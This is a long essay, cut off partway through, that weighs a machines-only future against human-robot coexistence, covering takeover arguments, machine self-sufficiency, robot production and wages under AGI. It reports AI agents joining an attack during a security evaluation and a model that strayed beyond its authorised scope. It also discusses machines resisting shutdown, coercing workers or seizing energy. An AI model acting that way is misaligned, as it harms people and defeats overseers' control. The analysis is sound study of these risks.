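# Robots Alone or a Shared Human-Robot Society: Which Future Is More Likely, and What Law and Policy Can Do

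## The two futures and the cases between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day match or exceed people at nearly every task. Writers on what would follow have mostly described one of two outcomes. The robots-alone future is a lasting state in which machines maintain a civilisation and no biological humans remain. The shared society is a lasting state in which people and highly capable machines live under common institutions and people keep real influence over their lives. "Robots" here means machine intelligences in general, including programs running in data centres.

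A robots-alone future requires machines that outlast humans and are self-sufficient, meaning they can power, repair and reproduce themselves without human labour. If machines killed everyone and then broke down for lack of spare parts, the outcome would not qualify, because the planet would have neither people nor robots. A shared society must be lasting, so two centuries of friendly coexistence that end with the last human death count as a stage on the way to the robots-alone future. A machine civilisation without sentience, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared to "a Disneyland without children", would still be a robots-alone future.

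Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual field. Alignment is how well a machine's behaviour serves what people want, though people disagree about which wants should count. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence should improve on present morality, as present morality improved on that of slave-owning times. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. Legal personhood is the standing to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Companies have it, though nobody thinks they are conscious, so a company can own a building or lose a lawsuit.

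### Cases that fit neither definition

In the most common case between the two futures, people survive but have no power. Disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, can be comfortable. The physicist Max Tegmark imagines a benevolent superintelligence that abolishes disease and poverty and divides the Earth into sectors, each free to make its own laws. It also forbids weapons, escape from surveillance and the building of any rival superintelligence. Many people in his scenario are still dissatisfied because they have no say in humanity's direction. By the definition above, this is not a shared society.

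Two variants help locate the boundary. A "gatekeeper" AI blocks rival superintelligences but otherwise leaves people to run their own affairs, which comes close to a shared society with one law that people cannot repeal. A "protector" AI hides its existence while steering events, so people believe they are in charge. People have real influence only if their decisions change what happens, so those living under a protector lack it, even though they would say they have it.

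Jerry Kaplan's *Humans Need Not Apply* considers a future in which machines farm people or keep them on a reserve, as people now do for endangered species such as chimpanzees. In 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was cheerful about a similar prospect, expecting people to become the robots' pampered pets. People on a reserve would be disempowered, and they would survive only as long as their keepers took an interest in them. The reserve could also be very small. A world with a few thousand people on an island would not count as robots-alone, so survival by itself is a poor measure of human prospects.

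Machines might also spread through space while people stay on Earth. The reachable universe extends for roughly 16 billion light years, and by one estimate settling a large part of it would enlarge the room for life by some 32 orders of magnitude. Nearly all of civilisation, measured by volume, could then be robots alone while Earth remained a shared society. Earth would count as shared if the machines elsewhere accepted limits on what they may do to it and people had some means of holding them to those limits. If the machines could take the planet back whenever they liked, it would be a reserve for people.

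The hardest case is that of descendants who are part machine. A person with a brain implant is still a biological human, but an uploaded mind, a working copy of someone's brain in software, is not, even if it remembers a childhood. A world of uploads alone would therefore count as robots alone, although many of the uploads would surely consider themselves human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the distinction between human and machine to disappear. Others, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist Robin Hanson, have written of machines as humanity's descendants. That idea belongs to the debate on succession, the replacement of humanity by machines regarded as its heirs. An advantage of the biological test is that observers can apply it without first settling what makes someone the same person over time.

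### The possibility that nobody builds such machines

Both futures depend on machines that may never be built. Gordon Moore, known for Moore's law on the growth of computing power, doubted that superintelligent machines would come for a long time, if ever, though he admitted he could not explain why. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. Physics does give a reason to think such machines are possible, since brains are arrangements of matter and no known law prevents other arrangements from computing better, but this argument doesn't show when they would arrive. The computer engineer Gordon Bell doubted they would arrive because he thought humanity would destroy itself first. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems proposed in 2000 that people should choose not to build AGI at all, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni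 has answered that international rivalry makes that choice impossible.

Moore, Pinker and Bell all spoke well before the present generation of systems. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in *Research acceleration*, of September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's rival Anthropic estimated in a September post on the pace of AI development that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its own AI research, up from under 1 per cent in February, although its own models made the ratings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on one of the ARC Prize Foundation's game-like tests,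 which people can solve in full. The best system had scored about half a per cent on the same test in March. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. These systems can also act well outside their instructions. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. Late in September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a successor model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This evidence, all of it about software, weakens the case that highly capable machines are out of reach, but it does not affect Bell's reason or Joy's proposal.

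### Likely, good, and open to choice

Arguments about the two futures often mix up which one is likely, which one is good, and which one people can choose. Wozniak was judging whether machine rule would be good when he made his remark about pets, while Etzioni's reply to Joy was about whether people can choose. A person can consistently believe that the robots-alone future is likely, that it would be terrible, and that a treaty could prevent it.

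The confusion does most damage where a forecast already contains a guess about what people will do. Let R stand for the robots-alone future and L for the adoption of some law meant to prevent it. Then

P(R) = P(L) × P(R given L) + P(not L) × P(R given not L).

Suppose, for illustration, that the law has an even chance of adoption and that R has a probability of 10 per cent with the law and 40 per cent without it. The overall forecast is 25 per cent. It would also be 25 per cent if the law made no difference and the probability were 25 per cent either way. A legislator deciding whether to act therefore needs to know the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which the overall forecast doesn't show. Bostrom's well-known claim that extinction is probably the "default path" sounds like an unconditional prediction when quoted alone, but it is also conditional, because he applies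 it to a world without substantial preparation for AI safety.

### Butler and Warwick on machine rule

The English writer Samuel Butler answered all three questions in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". He treats machines as a new kingdom of life and says that usefulness to people shapes them as natural selection shapes animals. He argues that people are making their own successors by daily giving machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves, and that machine supremacy is "simply a question of time". Humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, he predicts, and will probably be better off than in their present wild state.

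Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because they will need them. Machines cannot eat people as people eat sheep, and they depend on human hands to build, fuel and repair them and to turn their remains into new machines. Without humanity, they would fare at least as badly as people would without animals. But Butler says this dependence is complete only until machines can reproduce on their own. He concedes that they may, because people have an interest in bringing it about and machinery already helps to make machinery. Self-sufficient machines would therefore no longer have this reason to treat people kindly.

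Even before that point, the argument is weaker than it seems. An owner who needs workers has a reason to keep as many as the work requires, but this guarantees neither their number nor their comfort. Butler fills this gap by claiming that meat-eating has made livestock happier, which is hard to take seriously. In any case, he is describing domestication, so in his more optimistic forecast people are alive but powerless.

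Later in the letter, Butler reverses his position and calls for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if readers think this impossible, their servitude has already begun. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he repeats the kindness argument but attributes it to people who seem willing to "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future", and the danger lies in their willingness. It is safer to treat the conjecture as an argument he tried out than as his settled belief.

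Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a machine takeover, in which machines seize decisive power against people's will, was almost inevitable. Economic incentives drive automation forward. Some machines that modify themselves may drift towards a will to survive, and these are harder to switch off, so a takeover does not require any machine to start out wanting to rule. Arms races push armies to give their weapons more autonomy, and few governments could risk holding back alone. Machine minds can also grow almost without limit and go where people cannot. He concluded that humanity would soon be "an insignificant historical dot".

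Reviewers were not persuaded. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, complained that Warwick had credited the chess computer Deep Blue with deliberately letting Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match, and replied that people use computers, not the other way round. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, in the journal *Human Physiology*, thought that people could turn other machines against any that rebelled. That works only if the other machines stay loyal, so the reply assumes much of the alignment it was meant to make unnecessary. Warwick's timetable was wrong, since the publisher's blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years. That error doesn't weaken the argument about machines that resist being switched off, which depends on selection and not on a particular date.

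### Coexistence as policy and as law

The idea of a shared society has more practical origins, largely Japanese. In March 2004 Toyota (2004) announced "partner robots" that would serve as personal assistants, and linked the project to low birth rates, an ageing population and worry about the future supply of labour. A month later a study group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued a report on a human-robot coexistence society for 2025. Takahashi (2007), an official at the ministry, explained the reasoning behind the policy in an account of a May 2006 committee report. Japan's working population had been falling since 1999, and the ministry expected shortages in construction and nursing care as well as in factories. Takahashi wrote that no robot would be free of risk, that users would accept some danger in return for benefits, and that makers had to reduce hazards at the design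 stage. He added that the treatment of accidents under product liability law needed further study.

*New Robot Strategy* (Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, 2015) proposed a "robot barrier-free society", in which robots would routinely work alongside people of all ages, from children to the elderly. A quarter of Japan's population was by then 65 or older. The strategy also counted cars, telephones and houses as robots if they had enough sensing and intelligence, but it acknowledged the view that robots were still far less able than people to cope with varied situations. The organisers of the 2018 World Robot Summit adopted the same aim of a society in which humans and robots "cooperate and coexist".

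The officials were trying to fill jobs for which they expected too few workers. They planned for useful equipment to coexist with patients, customers and employers, so their plan provides little evidence about machines that could do without all of these people. It does show that a government can want robots in daily life and prepare for them years ahead.

Lawyers and engineers took up the phrase. Weng, Chen and Sun (2007), in *The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots*, argued that rules written for industrial robots would stop working once machines behaved autonomously. Industrial robots work away from the public, while a household robot has to deal with people in places that nobody has arranged for it. Their fuller treatment, *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), reported that technocrats in Japan, South Korea and elsewhere expected such a society by 2030. They proposed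 a legal framework around "safety intelligence", meant to deal with what they call open-texture risk, the hazard that arises when an autonomous machine meets situations its makers could not list in advance. They doubted that the novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order, could ever serve as the foundation.

This legal work assumes that people control legislators and courts, but it does not assume that coexistence will succeed. A workshop talk from the same year with the same main title, *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), called coexistence "not necessarily promising" and said its success depended on how well roboticists, manufacturers and legislators handled the problems of robots living alongside people. It proposed an international consortium to prepare legislation.

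Fifteen years later the field had a handbook. In *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, Weng and Pagallo (2024) concentrate on AI-enabled robots that look human, express themselves and lead users to treat them as if they were human. In the closing chapter, *Concluding Thoughts on Future Directions in the Law, Policy, and Regulation* (2024), they propose that regulators focus on the interaction between person and robot. They also note a view, which they call controversial, that some of these machines are beginning to display a rudimentary self-awareness.

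## Whether machines could keep going without people

Chips, cables and motors wear out, and people currently replace them. A robots-alone future is therefore physically possible only once machines can reproduce without human help, as Butler thought they might. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test of self-sufficiency. A population of AI systems passes if, were everyone to die tomorrow, it could keep copying itself indefinitely using the mines, factories, power stations and robots already in place. An AI that could in principle run a power station still fails if people are doing the work.

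Nothing in physics rules out machines that keep going without people. A bacterium builds a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals and a source of energy, without help. The industry behind today's AI is very far from being able to do the same. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and she wanted someone to do a proper count.

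### What people still do

Electricity is the most urgent need. People build and maintain the power stations and the grid, and even an AI that knew how to do this might not have enough robots to take over before the power failed. Cotra allows that the AI might improvise.

Mining supplies the raw materials, including the very pure quartz that manufacturers turn into silicon. Ore is unlikely to run short. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even much costlier ore would hardly slow an automated economy. The problem is that the work is spread across so many places. Lee argues that if robots do 99 per cent of the job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. The same applies to climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors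 to connect cables.

Chip plants are easier to reach but harder to run. According to Lee, thousands of people in Taiwan look after particular machines and know which settings prevent which faults. He suspects that most routine work in these plants is already automated. If so, the remaining workers do the jobs that are hardest to automate, such as fixing a broken machine in the middle of the night.

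Robots already help to build robots, but people build and staff the factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Most components are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's current output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

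Repair may be harder than manufacture. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is no substitute for a human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee points to Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels that move at four miles an hour. Six years ago he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't, and he suspects the reasons are reliability, repair costs and thin profit margins.

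Somebody also has to know how all of this fits together. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of the skill is tacit, meaning that workers have never written it down. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on the most valuable of these skills, because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. The first answer is convincing for chip plants, where demand is outrunning supply, but weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain, where nobody earns much by teaching a machine the trade. Learning by trial and error also takes time, and without people the existing equipment would be wearing out while the machines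 learned.

### Closure, and a factory that copies itself

NASA's engineers faced the same problem in a 1980 summer study. *Replicating systems concepts*, a chapter in the proceedings *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposed a lunar factory that could build copies of itself, each able to build more. It would start from a 100-ton "seed" and use only local materials and established processing techniques. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the planners chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much.

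The study's central difficulty was closure, the share of its own parts that a machine economy can make. A factory needs the right kinds of material and enough of each, and Freitas (1981) examined quantity in a separate paper on the design. Proving closure rigorously would require listing every screw, spring and rod in the factory, with the number of each, and showing that the factory could make them all. The study argued that closure was plausible but acknowledged that nobody knew how small a fully autonomous system could be.

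Take a factory of 100 tonnes that copies itself once a year at 95 per cent closure by weight. Its first copy needs 5 tonnes of parts from outside. In general, if M is the starting mass and c is the closure, the outside parts needed for doubling number n are

(1 − c) × M × 2^(n − 1).

After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, and the next doubling needs 5,120 tonnes from outside suppliers. Raising closure to 99 per cent cuts this to 1,024 tonnes, but that delays the problem by little more than two years. If the suppliers could send no more than 5 tonnes a year, the original system would stop doubling after its first copy and add 100 tonnes a year.

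A factory that has stopped growing still needs spare parts. If a tenth of a 100-tonne factory wears out each year, it needs 10 tonnes of replacements, half a tonne of which it cannot make. With 50 tonnes of these parts in store, it could run for a century, provided the parts did not deteriorate. A factory that doubled every year would use up the same store during its fourth doubling, even if nothing needed repair. Chips are light for their value, so machines that had lost their human suppliers might run on a stockpile for years while they learned to make chips themselves. If they stayed at 95 per cent closure, they would eventually run out of parts and stop.

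Closure by weight also leaves out instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes fallback versions of the lunar factory in which workers operate the machines from Earth, people supervise the computer, or people live inside the factory and help it replicate. Such a factory could make all its own parts and still stop if the people died.

### Five million robots, few of them versatile

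The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, 354,000 of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. The world average is still only 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Shipments of professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, rose by 24 per cent to almost 250,000.

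Humanoids are much rarer. In its first count, the federation found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, as Reuters reported in *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 were produced that year. Part of the gap may come from the federation's narrower definition, which leaves out consumer and military models and requires a robot to operate autonomously. Denain and Rivière also estimate that production has been doubling every six months. If that trend continued to 2031, it would give some 75 million humanoids, but they think the trend is probably anomalous because it starts from a tiny base and most of the buyers want robots for research or marketing.

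Few of these machines do much unscripted work. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI, and that carmakers were trying them out in single or double digits per plant. Inside Logistics reported that most uses were still pilots or took place in controlled environments. According to The Robot Report, the federation says humanoids must achieve human-level dexterity and productivity, among other things, before they can fill gaps in the workforce. Research systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, as Binder notes, but a useful worker has to succeed day after day in places that nobody has prepared.

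Small error rates matter a great deal when nobody is there to correct mistakes. Suppose a repair has 100 steps, each of which can fail independently. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the whole repair only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent per step, it completes the repair 99 per cent of the time. Lee recalls that the self-driving car company Waymo was handling 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that people then found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

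### How soon the loop could close

Once machines can do all the work, industry could grow very fast. Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Assuming that AGI exists but no other technology improves, he estimated that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth is much slower today largely because there would be nobody to staff extra factories, so the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. A fully automated economy would not have this limit because machines could build more machines to do the work.

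The start would be slower. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, call this kind of growth an "industrial explosion" and discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. In *When will AI transform the physical world?* they describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines replicate autonomously, and finally factories build with atomic precision. Machines could become self-sufficient only with the second phase. During the first, output might rise sharply, but every mine and power station would still depend on people wearing head cameras and following instructions through earpieces.

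Binder thinks a few tasks that resist automation would not be much of an obstacle to growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, by which time he expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks. This is a good argument about growth, but it assumes that people are alive to do those tasks. Without people, machines that had not yet learned them might be unable to keep running.

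Lee doubts that companies will hurry to automate the last part of the work. It is usually cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor, automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest. Both arguments could hold, depending on how fast the economy grows. Companies in a fast-growing economy would run short of workers and have a strong reason to replace the last of them, while those in a slower one could stay at 99 per cent for decades because the remaining workers cost so little.

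Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Denain and Rivière think that if robots could suddenly do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories still run by people could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five more years at the upper rate would yield 50 million, which is comparable with Cotra's guess at the number of people now needed. Factories could therefore build enough robots by her ten-year date, but only if the leap in ability comes very soon and the robots last for years.

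Cotra believes robots lack good minds more than good bodies. Binder's evidence supports her on dexterity, since people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks. But human mechanics maintained those manipulators, so the evidence doesn't address Lee's point about durability. Lee's estimate of 50 years is largely an intuition drawn from delivery robots and self-driving cars, whose engineers had no AI that could take on much of the design work. Ten years looks too early to be the most likely date, given the current state of robot repair and the work humanoids now do, but the case for 50 years weakens considerably if AI becomes a good engineer.

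Another route would avoid most of the supply chain. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Machines made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen would need no special quartz and no mine in Chile, so closure would be far easier. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop, even with very capable AI. Cotra gives no date but is unwilling to call the chance very low.

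The number of people needed to keep machines running may become small enough to matter long before it reaches zero. Cotra warns that if AI systems needed only a few thousand people, they might find enough volunteers or coerce enough workers. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low without robots that can do nearly everything, because the remaining jobs are spread over the whole world. He would change his mind about the timing if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots grew quickly, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could adapt machines to them by fitting bigger knobs.

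## Competition for work, land and energy

Machines can undercut people at work long before they can run a civilisation without human help. Even if nobody wishes the displaced workers any harm, wages might fall below the price of food, housing and fuel, leaving anyone without another income unable to pay for them.

### A wage of five cents

Economists often answer this fear with comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain trade between nations. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than a rival would. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example. Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

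Suppose a machine rents for $0.50 an hour and can make 100 units of good A or 10 units of good B in that time. A person can make one unit of either in an hour. The machine is better at making both, but it gives up 10 units of A for every unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person should therefore make B and buy A.

Competition between machine owners pushes the price of A down to half a cent and the price of B to five cents. An hour spent on A would earn the person $0.005, while an hour spent on B earns $0.05. Specialising has raised the wage tenfold, as the principle promises, and a ten-hour day now brings in 50 cents. If food and shelter cost $10 a day, the person needs 200 hours of work to pay for each day of life. In general,

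wage = machine rent × (the person's hourly output ÷ the machine's hourly output).

Matthew Barnett makes the same point in an essay for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025). Comparative advantage means both sides gain from trade, but it sets no minimum on what either earns.

If machine time is cheap, anything that machines can make without limit should be cheap too. The person in the example can still make one unit of B in an hour, and can now trade it for 10 units of A instead of spending the hour making one unit of A. The wage falls below the cost of living only if some necessity stays expensive while machine labour gets cheap. Land and energy are the most likely to stay expensive, because machines need them too. Suppose the plot that feeds one person could earn $10 a day if it were used for solar panels to power a data centre. Its owner will then want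 at least $10 a day to keep growing food on it, however cheap the harvesting robots are.

### What could keep wages up

Scarce machine time would change the result. If a chip shortage raised the rent for machine time from $0.50 to $100 an hour while the cost of living stayed at $10 a day, the human wage would rise to $10 an hour, and one hour's work would cover a day's living costs.

Salib and Goldstein base their long-run hopes for human labour on a hypothetical AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI never runs out of better uses for its processors. If it is short of chips, it would do well to hire people, who don't need chips to live, to look after its server racks, and it could pay them in energy or vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy instead, this arrangement fails, because people also need energy and get less done with it than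 the AI does. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

They think trade of the first kind could last a very long time. That seems too hopeful, since factories make chips from energy and materials that machines could supply for themselves. Chips will stay scarce only until there are enough factories. If Binder is right that an automated economy could double its output about once a year, that may take decades at most. After that, whatever is still scarce will probably be something people also need.

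People may also go on paying for human work because a human does it. A machine cannot be a human singer or a human priest, so the five-cent ceiling doesn't apply. Salib and Goldstein add that as machine-made goods get cheaper, spending may shift towards whatever still needs slow human labour. Something similar happened in the twentieth century, when farming and manufacturing became much more efficient and shrank as a share of the economy. The economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is very strong. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), he asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Human workers would also need customers who own land or capital. People who own neither can sell services to one another, but they still have to buy food from the owners.

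The law could reserve good B for human producers. Its price would then rise to whatever buyers were willing to pay, and the wage would rise with it. This would in effect tax buyers, who might pay $10 for something a machine could make for five cents. Such a rule is easier to enforce for judges than for shoes, because shoes can be imported from a country without the rule. Barnett expects regulation, and distrust of machines as managers and governors, to protect some jobs for a while.

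### Two models and a disagreement about land

Restrepo assumes that AGI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which it does not. In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves, but only because wages there are too low to make automation worthwhile.

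In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H).

Here Q is the stock of compute, H is all human skill measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Each worker earns A times the compute that would replace them, which is a more general form of the five-cent rule. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all computers. But he also cites a long-run limit of 10^54 for computers, and the computing power of all human brains together would be negligible compared with that.

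Even so, Restrepo concludes that total wages would end up no lower than before AGI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what it used to produce. If the wider economy is already efficient, the move cannot raise total output, so the workers must have been contributing at least as much outside the zone, and a competitive market would have paid them for it. This result covers only total wages, and individual workers can still lose badly. Wages for a skill drop suddenly if better software allows machines to learn the last task that depended on it, but adjust gradually if a shortage of compute holds automation back.

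The proof also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. As Restrepo acknowledges, people in a zone that needs land or energy would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. He answers in a footnote that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land. That may be true of people as a group, but a worker who owns no land receives none of the rent.

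Barnett's long-run argument starts from this scarcity. He writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

L is labour, including machines that do the work of people, K is equipment and buildings, W is land, and A is now the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × Y ÷ L. If labour and equipment both grow by a factor g while land and technology stay fixed, the wage is multiplied by g^(−c). If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage and a millionfold expansion cuts it to a quarter of its original level. Wages can fall faster at first if AI workers multiply more quickly than the factories and railways they use. If a is 0.6, ten times as much labour with no new equipment would cut the wage by 60 per cent.

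Better technology, by contrast, raises wages, and Barnett thinks it could keep them up for many years, though he doubts it can do so forever. Even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, the scarcity of land and energy starts to push wages down. In farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, starvation limited how far wages could fall, because deaths made labour scarcer. Machines would remove that limit by replacing the missing workers, and wages could fall to the cost of running a machine.

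Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. The 2045 guess looks high if robots stay as poor at repairs as they are now, since people could still sell work that is in short supply. His long-run argument is harder to dispute, though it would weaken if machines got most of their room and power in deserts or in space, where they would not compete with farmers.

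### Horses

English horses went through much the same thing a century ago. The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to below 2 million by 1924. He observed that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. The economist Wassily Leontief had already compared workers with horses in the early 1980s.

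Critics of the comparison between workers and horses point out that people can learn new trades. Farm workers moved into factories and their grandchildren into offices, while a horse had little to offer besides its strength. This is a good reply to fears about tractors or computers, but a weak one for AGI, which could learn the new trades as well. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee gave a better reason to doubt the comparison in *Foreign Affairs* in 2015: unlike horses, people can own capital and vote.

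Horse numbers fell largely because owners stopped breeding animals they had no use for, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. The comparison with horses is therefore a fair guide to what might happen to wages, but it is a guide to survival only for people who have lost both their property and their say in government.

### Living from capital and land

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), on the website of the automation company Mechanize, predicts that wages will collapse but most people's living standards will soar, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Barnett's formula shows how this could happen. With c at 0.1, the thousandfold expansion that halves the wage also multiplies total output and land rent about 500 times. A family with even a small piece of land or a modest portfolio of shares could live far better than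 it did on its old wages.

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini they find on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

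In practice, rich and poor people own different mixes of assets, and the difference favours the rich. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house is no use for making robots or chips, and most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Barnett expects machines to bid for that kind of asset, but few people will want to move to Montana to protect their wealth.

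Trammell and Patel also argue that inequality used to correct itself. Tools lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so saving by the rich lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Robots that can work without people would end this correction, and those who save the most and invest the best would then own an ever larger share of all wealth. The public may not be able to buy the best investments, since private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

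The economist Brian Albrecht thinks the prediction that capital will take all income treats an extreme case as the likely one. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), published in his newsletter Economic Forces, he argues that labour's share of income reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or if the return on capital always stays above what savers demand, however much capital there is. Scarce land would lower that return. Rapid progress would also make machines obsolete sooner, so investors would need more income to cover the loss. He finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there. This is a good objection to the claim that capital will take everything, but the quarter of Americans who have no capital might still face years of falling wages before its share levels off.

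People who do own capital could gradually become poorer relative to other owners. If a household spends all its returns while other owners reinvest theirs and the economy doubles every year, the household's share of total wealth falls about a thousandfold in ten years. It can still buy as many robots as before, but less land, because land prices rise with bidders' total wealth.

Human owners could also lose their property all at once, through expropriation or violent revolution, which Barnett does not rule out. Owners who contribute no work depend entirely on courts and police to uphold their claims, and a state that no longer needs taxpayers may have little reason to protect them. If the law lets machines own property, people will also compete with owners that never retire and may spend almost nothing on themselves.

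### Taxes, public funds and reserved land

Most rich countries fund their governments largely by taxing work, so falling wages would cut public revenue just as more people needed help. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025), Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School compares this prospect with earlier upheavals that led to the welfare state, the income tax and value added tax, and adds that governments sometimes responded late.

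*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes a two-stage plan. In the first stage, while people still do most of the consuming, governments would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A permanent 25 per cent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 per cent wage tax combined with a one-time 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. As wages shrink, more of the burden falls on wealth, but owners still have a reason to invest.

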